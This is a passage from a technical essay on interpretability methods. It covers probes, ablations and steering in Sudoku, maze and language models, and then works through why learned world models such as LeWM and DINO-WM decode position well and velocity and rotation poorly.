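
Replacing the high-level state in Sudoku with one from another puzzle moved the network's answer towards that puzzle's solution and even overwrote some of the given clues, so the high-level state evidently holds the solution as it develops. In the maze, the low-level state holds the path for most of the run. The probes did not reveal this difference, because at the last step they decoded whether the path was valid about equally well from either state (95.7% and 92.1%).

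The maze results also depended heavily on the type of intervention. Zeroing the low-level state had little effect, but replacing it severely impaired performance. A likely reason is that the network can rebuild a missing state from the maze and the other state, but cannot detect when a complete, plausible path belongs to a different maze.

### Good probes and wrong answers

A model's own answers offer another comparison. Liang and colleagues' probes decoded the relation between two shapes fairly well. The researchers then gave the models the same pairs and asked them to complete a line of text with one of the eight relations. The macro-F1 scores of four of the eight models were:

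| Model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.714 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.725 | 0.344 |

Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.028. Some of the gap is therefore due to a preference for certain words. Correcting for such preferences raised the range of scores across all eight models from 0.028–0.344 to 0.142–0.380, still far below the probes' scores. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

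Steering also failed. Liang and colleagues tried to make the models answer "parallel" by adding the difference between the average activations for unconstrained and parallel pairs to the models' activations. At the greatest strength, this worked in at most 7.0% of cases, while random directions produced the same answer in 0.5–8.2%. For the state of the whole sketch, steering never produced the intended answer.

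They also corrupted one shape's input with noise and then restored its clean activations at a later layer. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75–84% of the cases where the noise had changed it. This shows that the information reaches the probe through those activations, but not that the model uses it, because the result measures the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer.

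Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised the scores of their answers to 0.637–0.699. Fine-tuning can change the representation as well as the readout, so Liang and colleagues don't conclude that the models already had the knowledge and only lacked a way to express it. A model that answers a direct question wrongly might also still use the relation to predict the rest of a drawing file.

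### What a failed ablation leaves open

The main reply to the ablation results is that the ablations may not have removed the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two activations. A layer stores a yes-or-no variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy without loss. The ablation does no damage if the network uses the second copy, even though the network depends on $y$ completely. If the network uses the first copy instead, its performance collapses while the layer still contains $y$.

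Both patterns occur in trained networks. Jiang studied small transformers, state-space models and RNNs that track a property of a sequence, such as how deeply its brackets are nested or whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After deleting one probe direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's chance-adjusted accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, the deletion still reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third.

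A stronger method, which Elazar and colleagues had already used, repeats the deletion. The researcher fits a probe, removes its directions, fits another to the remainder, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang compared the effect with that of deleting random subspaces of the same dimension. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy when the variable was erased, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces. One of them, a version of Mamba fine-tuned to track odd and even, had lost only 0.02% when a single direction was deleted. That direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it had hardly changed the network's activations.

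This weakens the evidence that the network doesn't use the Sudoku and maze variables. Rodrigues and Kang removed one direction per probe, but many of their maze probes learned a different direction in each training run. For example, probes for whether a cell is a junction were 77.8% accurate in the high-level state, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 across runs. Several directions evidently carry the information, so deleting one leaves the rest. The results show that the network doesn't depend on those particular directions, but it may still use the variables.

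Jiang's experiments don't prove the opposite either. The probed variables were the answers the networks had to produce, so we would expect the networks to rely on them heavily. A row violation in Sudoku is a by-product that the network never has to report, so we can't infer its importance from tasks where the probed variable is the output. Repeated deletion also removes only what linear probes can find, and the network may go on using a variable that remains in nonlinear form. The deleted directions may also carry other variables correlated with the target, and losing those may cause some of the damage. Comparing against random subspaces of the same size doesn't control for this.

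The network may also compensate for the damage. Hu and colleagues note that later components partly make up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies between inputs. Similarly, suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region.

If an ablation leaves performance unchanged, that result is worth reporting only if a new probe, trained after the ablation, can no longer decode the variable. If the new probe succeeds, the ablation has to be repeated on the larger subspace. If performance then drops, the next step is to check whether the network makes the particular mistakes that losing this variable would cause. Changing the variable is a more convincing test than erasing it, because the change should produce a specific new behaviour. Nanda and colleagues' edits to the owner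 of a disc in the Othello network passed this kind of test.

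## A worked case: position, orientation and velocity in learned world models

A latent world model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will change without predicting the pictures themselves. An encoder turns a video frame into an activation vector, and a predictor estimates the next frame's vector from the current one and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm. A planner can use the predictor to test many sequences of actions and choose the one predicted to end closest to a goal. Probes applied to the encoder's vectors tend to decode positions almost perfectly, velocities less well and the orientation of some objects hardly at all.

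### Scores in three environments

*LeWorldModel* describes LeWM, a network whose encoder compresses each frame into a vector of 192 activations. Training minimises the predictor's error plus a regulariser that pushes the vectors towards a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Without the regulariser, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same vector. The paper compares LeWM with two other world models. PLDM also learns its encoder from the videos, but with a different regulariser. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image network already trained on about 124 million images, and represents each frame with about 200 times as many vectors as LeWM.

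In the TwoRoom environment, a dot moves through a door between two rooms. In PushT, a dot pushes a T-shaped block. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down elsewhere. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values, first for a linear probe and then for an MLP probe. Yaw is rotation around the vertical axis.

| Target | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
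| TwoRoom: dot position | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.824 / 0.999 |
| PushT: dot position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| PushT: block position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| PushT: block angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Cube: gripper position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.996 / 0.999 |
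| Cube: arm joint positions | 0.706 / 0.742 | 0.695 / 0.728 | 0.808 / 0.870 |
| Cube: arm joint velocities | 0.095 / 0.386 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.763 / 0.852 |
| Cube: gripper yaw | 0.124 / 0.213 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.828 / 0.917 |
| Cube: cube quaternion | 0.087 / 0.224 | 0.066 / 0.218 | 0.257 / 0.411 |
| Cube: cube yaw | 0.062 / 0.164 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.176 / 0.304 |

The paper also reports mean squared errors. For LeWM and PLDM, these are close to 1 where the correlation is close to 0, so the targets evidently have a variance of about 1, and $R^2$ is about 1 minus the error. For example, the linear probe's error for the block angle in LeWM is 0.187, and 1 minus the squared correlation is 0.186.

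DINO-WM's linear errors don't fit this pattern. Its error for the dot in PushT is 1.888, although the correlation is 0.977. The predictions must be shifted or stretched, and correcting that would bring the error down to about 0.05. A penalty on large weights can't explain the error, because shrinking the predictions all the way to the average would give an error of only 1. Judged by raw error, DINO-WM's dot position would seem harder to decode than its cube quaternion (1.596), which the probe barely decodes, so the correlations give a more sensible ranking.

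*LeWorldModel* suggests that fine rotational detail is hard to encode in compact vectors, regardless of how the network is trained. This is one of several hypotheses, and the scores for the T-shaped block make it doubtful as a general rule.

### A test for each explanation

Each explanation predicts a different result if a researcher changes the probe, the target, the data or the network:

| Explanation | Predicted result | Test |
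|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Even strong probes do badly, and so do decoders on the raw frames | Train a strong probe with ample data on the layer, and another decoder on the raw input |
| High degree | A nonlinear probe removes most of the linear probe's error | Compare linear, polynomial and MLP probes on the same vectors |
| Topology | The large errors gather around one angle | Plot the error against the angle, then recode the angle as sine and cosine |
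| Spread | The readout needs many random dimensions, and fewer once other factors stop varying | Measure capacity with the other factors free and again with them fixed |
| Small variance | The score rises with larger activations, a weaker penalty or more examples | Rescale the activations and plot learning curves |
| Training | The score changes although the architecture and the probe stay the same | Change the training data or the objective |
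| Dataset | Control labels score nearly as well, or the score drops on new episodes | Use control labels that keep the suspected shortcut, and split the data by episode |

Published results can replace some of these tests, but only if the set-up is known. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) changed LeWM's training objective and repeated the PushT probes. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* probed LeWM and two models that also learn from rewards, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, on simple mechanical systems. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) added levels on top of LeWM, each predicting further ahead. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) learned a two-dimensional description of a real pendulum from video.

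| Paper | Coding of angles | Frames behind each vector or prediction | Does an object look the same at several angles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeWorldModel* | A quaternion for the cube; not stated for single angles | One | The cube does if its faces are alike |
| Gao and Xu | As in LeWorldModel | One | No |
| *Understanding the limits of latent world models* | Sine and cosine | Three for LeWM and TD-MPC2, a running memory for DreamerV3 | No |
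| Zhang and colleagues | Two numbers for a single angle, six for the cube | One | As in LeWorldModel for the cube |
| Martini and colleagues | No probe targets | Two | No |

Two numbers for an angle suggest a sine and a cosine, and six for the cube match the continuous code for 3D rotations.

### Velocity from one frame

LeWM's encoder processes one frame at a time, and a still frame doesn't show motion, so the obvious reason for its low scores on velocity is that the information is missing.

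*Understanding the limits of latent world models* tested this directly on CartPole, in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The researchers trained networks with one frame or three, with or without the true velocities as an extra input. The velocity errors are percentages of the shuffled-target control's error:

| Input | LeWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 130.4 | 130.6 |
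| Three frames | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| One frame and true velocities | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Three frames and true velocities | 1.3 | 1.9 |

With one frame, the probes did worse than the control, probably because they fitted accidental patterns in their training data. Adding two more frames removed most of the error. This is causal evidence, since the researchers changed only the input. Missing information also explains most of the gap between position and velocity here. Across the three mechanical systems, errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and angles and 3–22% for velocities.

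The extra frames helped LeWM's probe because it read three consecutive vectors at once, while the encoder still processed each frame separately. The velocity was in the differences between vectors, like the movement decoded from grid cells. A probe therefore can't recover velocity from a single LeWM vector.

DreamerV3 is an exception. Its error was 9.5% without the true velocities as input and 8.1% with them, so something other than missing information must have kept the error high. The paper suggests that DreamerV3's predictor may have performed worse because only its encoder received the velocities.

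The joint velocities in OGBench-Cube are harder to explain. DINOv2 processes single images, but an MLP on DINO-WM's vectors decoded the velocities with a correlation of 0.852. This is probably because a script made the arm approach the cube, grip it and carry it to a target, so the arm's pose partly predicts its motion. If one frame is enough for 0.852, the number of frames can't explain why LeWM reached only 0.386, so its encoder must have dropped some of the useful detail or stored it in a form that the MLP could not decode. However, the paper doesn't specify which of DINO-WM's activations the probe took as input, and a larger input makes it easier for the probe to recognise an episode and recall its velocities.

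A researcher could train a decoder on the true joint positions alone and use its score as a baseline to find out how much of the velocity score comes from the script. A second test would use recordings in which the arm passes through the same poses at different speeds and in different directions.

A linear probe may fail to decode velocity even when the layer contains complete information about it. Martini and colleagues encoded two frames at a time, and the network arranged the pendulum's states in a ring. A state's direction from the centre corresponds to the angle, and its distance from the centre corresponds to the angular velocity plus a constant. If all angles were equally common and independent of velocity, a linear probe on the two coordinates would have an $R^2$ of 0 for velocity, because the states at each velocity would be spread evenly around the centre. A nonlinear probe could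 recover velocity by computing the distance from the centre.

### A cube that looks the same four times per turn

Probes recovered the cube's yaw poorly from all three networks, even when the probe was an MLP. *LeWorldModel* doesn't say whether the cube's faces differ, but it describes another test that changed "the cube's color", which suggests that the cube has only one. If so, a cube lying on the table looks the same after every quarter turn, and an image can't show which of four yaws is correct.

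Suppose that every yaw is equally common and the target is a number from −180° to 180°. The picture leaves four candidates, 90° apart, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. As the cube turns, this average moves through a range of 90°, while the true yaw covers 360°. The highest possible $R^2$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{90}{360}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{16},$$

which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. If the targets are the sine and cosine, the four candidates cancel out and the best $R^2$ is 0.

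LeWM's correlation of 0.164 and PLDM's 0.106 are below this limit, which fits the symmetry explanation. DINO-WM's 0.304 is slightly above it, so its probe used some other information. Some yaws may be more common than others, or the gripper may reveal the yaw when it lines up with the cube to hold it. Even so, DINO-WM is a large network with near-perfect position scores, so missing information is the best explanation for its low score on the cube's yaw.

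Two simple experiments can test whether the cube's symmetry explains the poor decoding. One is to paint a face of the cube, retrain LeWM and probe it again. The other is to keep the images unchanged and train an MLP to predict $\cos 4\theta$ and $\sin 4\theta$, which repeat every quarter turn and so depend only on rotation that the images can show. If the MLP decodes these well, symmetry was the problem, but if it fails, the encoder has lost even the visible part of the rotation.

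The quaternion has the same ambiguity and two more difficulties. First, $q$ and $-q$ represent the same orientation, and no continuous rule can choose between them for every orientation, though one can if the cube's orientations cover only a limited range. Second, rare tilts of the cube could dominate the average error. A cube lying flat turns only around the vertical axis, so two of the four numbers in its quaternion stay near zero, and rescaling them to a variance of 1 makes their values during a tilt very large. LeWM's linear error is 1.019 ± 12.596. If the second number is a standard deviation over test frames, a few frames have very large errors. Reporting the error for each of the four numbers separately would show whether the tilts are responsible.

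Symmetry doesn't explain why the gripper's yaw is hard to decode from LeWM. An MLP probe reached a correlation of 0.917 on DINO-WM's vectors, so the pictures evidently contain the information, but only 0.213 on LeWM's. *LeWorldModel* also trained a decoder to redraw scenes from LeWM's vectors. Its drawings kept the layout of the scene but lost some of the gripper's angle, which fits the low correlation. Those drawings came from predicted vectors, however, so the predictor may have caused part of the loss.

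The same problem may affect the joint positions. Their score is an average over several joints, and the gripper's position depends on most of these joints and is almost perfectly readable. The joints that place the gripper may score well, while the wrist joint that turns it lowers the average. Separate scores for each joint would show whether this is the case.

### The T-shaped block and nonlinear coding

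A T looks the same only after a full turn, so a single frame determines its angle. For LeWM, the MLP probe's error on the angle was 0.021, 89% lower than the linear probe's 0.187, as the degree explanation predicts. The MLP's error was also 92% lower for the dot and about 97% lower for the block's position. All three variables are partly nonlinear in LeWM's vectors, and the angle is the most nonlinear.

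A linear probe can decode an angle better than a position. On DINO-WM, a linear probe had a correlation of 0.979 for the block's angle in PushT but only 0.824 for the dot's position in TwoRoom. Both environments used the same frozen encoder, and an MLP probe raised the correlation for the dot's position to 0.999. How linearly the encoder represents a variable depends on the images as well as on the kind of variable.

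In OGBench-Cube, the MLP probe's error on LeWM was only 2–6% lower than the linear probe's for the three orientation targets. High degree can't explain these low scores unless the variables are too complicated for the MLP as well. The joint velocities are in between, with a 20% reduction.

Gao and Xu provide the clearest evidence that the two kinds of probe can disagree. Their network has the same encoder architecture as LeWM, but it learns to predict up to five steps ahead directly from the current vector and the planned actions, instead of one step at a time. These are the mean squared errors on PushT:

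| Target | Linear, LeWM | Linear, new objective | MLP, LeWM | MLP, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot position | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Block position | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Block angle | 0.187 | 0.314 | 0.021 | 0.009 |

Under the new objective, a linear probe decoded the block's angle less accurately, but an MLP's error more than halved. A researcher who ran only linear probes would conclude that the network had lost information about the angle. Gao and Xu suggest that predicting the results of several actions forces the encoder to keep the details that affect later motion and contact. This is plausible, but they also changed the predictor. Their LeWM scores are identical to the published ones, so small differences in how the two groups trained their probes could also contribute. Probing several training runs of each network would show whether the difference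 is larger than chance variation between runs.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* varied the difficulty of the input while keeping its information. It replaced LeWM's images with the five numbers that describe CartPole's state, recoded by a fixed, invertible mixing network. With one mixing layer, which recodes the state linearly, the position error stayed at about 0.5%. With a second layer, which makes the recoding nonlinear, the error rose above 1.5%. Nonlinearity made the state harder to recover, but its effect was much smaller than that of a missing velocity, which produced a 130% error.

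### Coding an angle as one number

*LeWorldModel* doesn't state how it coded the T-shaped block's angle, so it is unclear whether topology affected the block's score. If the target was a single number and all angles were equally common, a continuous MLP could be exact everywhere outside a 7.6° window around the cut and still have LeWM's error of 0.021. The topological obstruction could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the remaining error.

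The size of the individual errors doesn't settle the question. In the idealised case with the narrow window, the squared errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The paper reports a similar value, 0.139, again assuming that its second numbers are standard deviations over frames. If so, a few large errors make up most of the total in both cases. But this can happen without a cut, since LeWM's errors for the dot's position, which has no cut, are even more uneven (0.004 ± 0.056). Only a plot of the error against the angle could show whether the large errors gather in one place.

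Topology alone cannot explain the probe failures in OGBench-Cube. On a clean circle, a linear probe still recovers an angle coded as one number with an $R^2$ of 0.61 (a correlation of 0.78), and a good MLP probe gets close to 1. The MLP probe on LeWM reached a correlation of only 0.213 for the gripper's yaw. Recoding the yaw as a sine and a cosine would remove the topological obstruction but leave most of the error.

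*Understanding the limits of latent world models* encoded angles as a sine and a cosine, as recommended, and measured error along the shorter arc of the circle. Errors for positions and angles were low in most conditions. In Pendulum, one of the paper's three environments, the pole's angle is the only position. The results show that this encoding works, but the paper didn't also probe the angle as a single number, so we can't tell how much the encoding helped.

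### Spread and variance in a regularised layer

None of the papers measured manifold capacity, so the spread explanation remains untested. One comparison is consistent with it: a linear probe on LeWM predicted the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996 in TwoRoom, where only the dot moves, and 0.974 in PushT, where the block also moves and turns. But the two environments differ in many other ways, including the dot's range of positions. A proper test would use only PushT and fix the block in place for some of the probe's data.

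Low variance is an unlikely explanation for LeWM's linear scores. Its regulariser pushes every direction of the layer towards the same variance, so if it succeeds, no readable variable can lie in a direction with too little variance for a ridge probe to detect. The regulariser doesn't guarantee that each variable gets its own direction. Turning the gripper changes only a few pixels, and the encoder may not have amplified that change above the effects of everything else in the scene. Small size can't be the only reason, because the cube is also small and its position is almost perfectly readable. Learning curves and probes with different penalties would test this further, but the papers don't report them.

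### How the objective shapes the scores

The same regulariser could make angles harder to decode linearly. If a layer's activations follow a multivariate normal distribution exactly, every weighted sum of them is normally distributed. The cosine of a uniformly distributed angle is not normally distributed, because its values cluster near −1 and 1, so no linear probe on that layer can recover it exactly.

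The limit follows from the best arrangement the encoder could choose. It would use two activations, $x$ and $y$, and let the angle be the direction of the point $(x, y)$ from the centre. Since the points form a normal cloud instead of a circle, their distance from the centre varies, and a linear probe can't divide by it. The average $R^2$ for the sine and cosine is then

$$\frac{\pi}{4} \approx 0.785,$$

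and no other arrangement does better. For an evenly distributed position, the limit is much higher, at $3/\pi$, or about 0.955. An MLP has neither limit. The regulariser thus predicts that linear probes will rank positions above angles even if the layer contains both perfectly.

LeWM's results on PushT roughly fit this account. Linear probes had an $R^2$ of about 0.95 for the dot's position and 0.81 for the block's angle, and the gap almost disappeared with MLP probes. The angle's linear score is slightly above the limit of 0.785, which is possible if the layer is not perfectly normal, the angles are not evenly distributed or the target was a single number. PLDM's result is a problem for this account because its linear score for the angle was even lower, although its regulariser doesn't require a normal distribution. Training LeWM with several strengths of the regulariser and probing each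 version would test the prediction directly.

A prediction objective may also favour variables that are easy to predict, because the encoder can lower the loss by dropping those that are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained stacks of up to four levels, with each level predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. In a maze with a four-legged robot, probes could read the robot's overall position at every level, but the pose and motion of its body became harder to read at higher levels. In another environment, the position of a dot that sometimes jumped to a random place also became harder to read, while the position of the controlled dot remained readable.

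The effect was larger in environments whose fastest variables changed much faster than their slowest. In the median maze episode, the body changed about 6.4 times as fast as the position. In PushT and OGBench-Cube, the fastest variables changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, and there was little effect. The effect therefore doesn't readily explain the low yaw scores, although a variable could still be hard to predict for other reasons.

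### Splits and controls

Consecutive video frames are almost identical. If a researcher splits frames at random, most test frames have close neighbours in the training set, and a strong probe can score well by recognising the episode. *LeWorldModel* doesn't say how it split its data, and it reports no control labels or random-initialisation baseline for the probes. This casts some doubt on the high scores it reports, especially DINO-WM's for velocity, but this kind of leak can't explain the low scores because it only raises them.

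*Understanding the limits of latent world models* split its data by whole episodes, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and its errors for positions and angles were still small. No episode appeared in both sets, so near-duplicate frames across the two sets can't explain the small errors. The shuffled-target control would not expose a shortcut like the arm's script, because shuffling also destroys the connection between pose and velocity.

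### Is rotation itself hard to encode?

According to *LeWorldModel*, the difficulty concerns fine rotations and occurs in compact vectors whatever the training. The claim about compact vectors fits the gripper's yaw, which probes decoded well from DINO-WM's many vectors per frame and badly from the single vectors of LeWM and PLDM. But DINO-WM was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or training made the difference. When the paper varied the size of LeWM's vectors, planning in PushT hardly improved beyond about 184 activations. It didn't report probe scores for these versions, and PushT has no gripper. Training versions of LeWM with larger vectors on OGBench-Cube and probing them for the gripper's yaw would test the explanation.

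The explanation is less convincing for the cube, since DINO-WM also failed and its representation isn't compact. The T-shaped block and the poles are further evidence that rotation isn't generally hard to recover. Their rotation is visible and moves a larger part of the picture, and an MLP can recover almost all of it from compact vectors.
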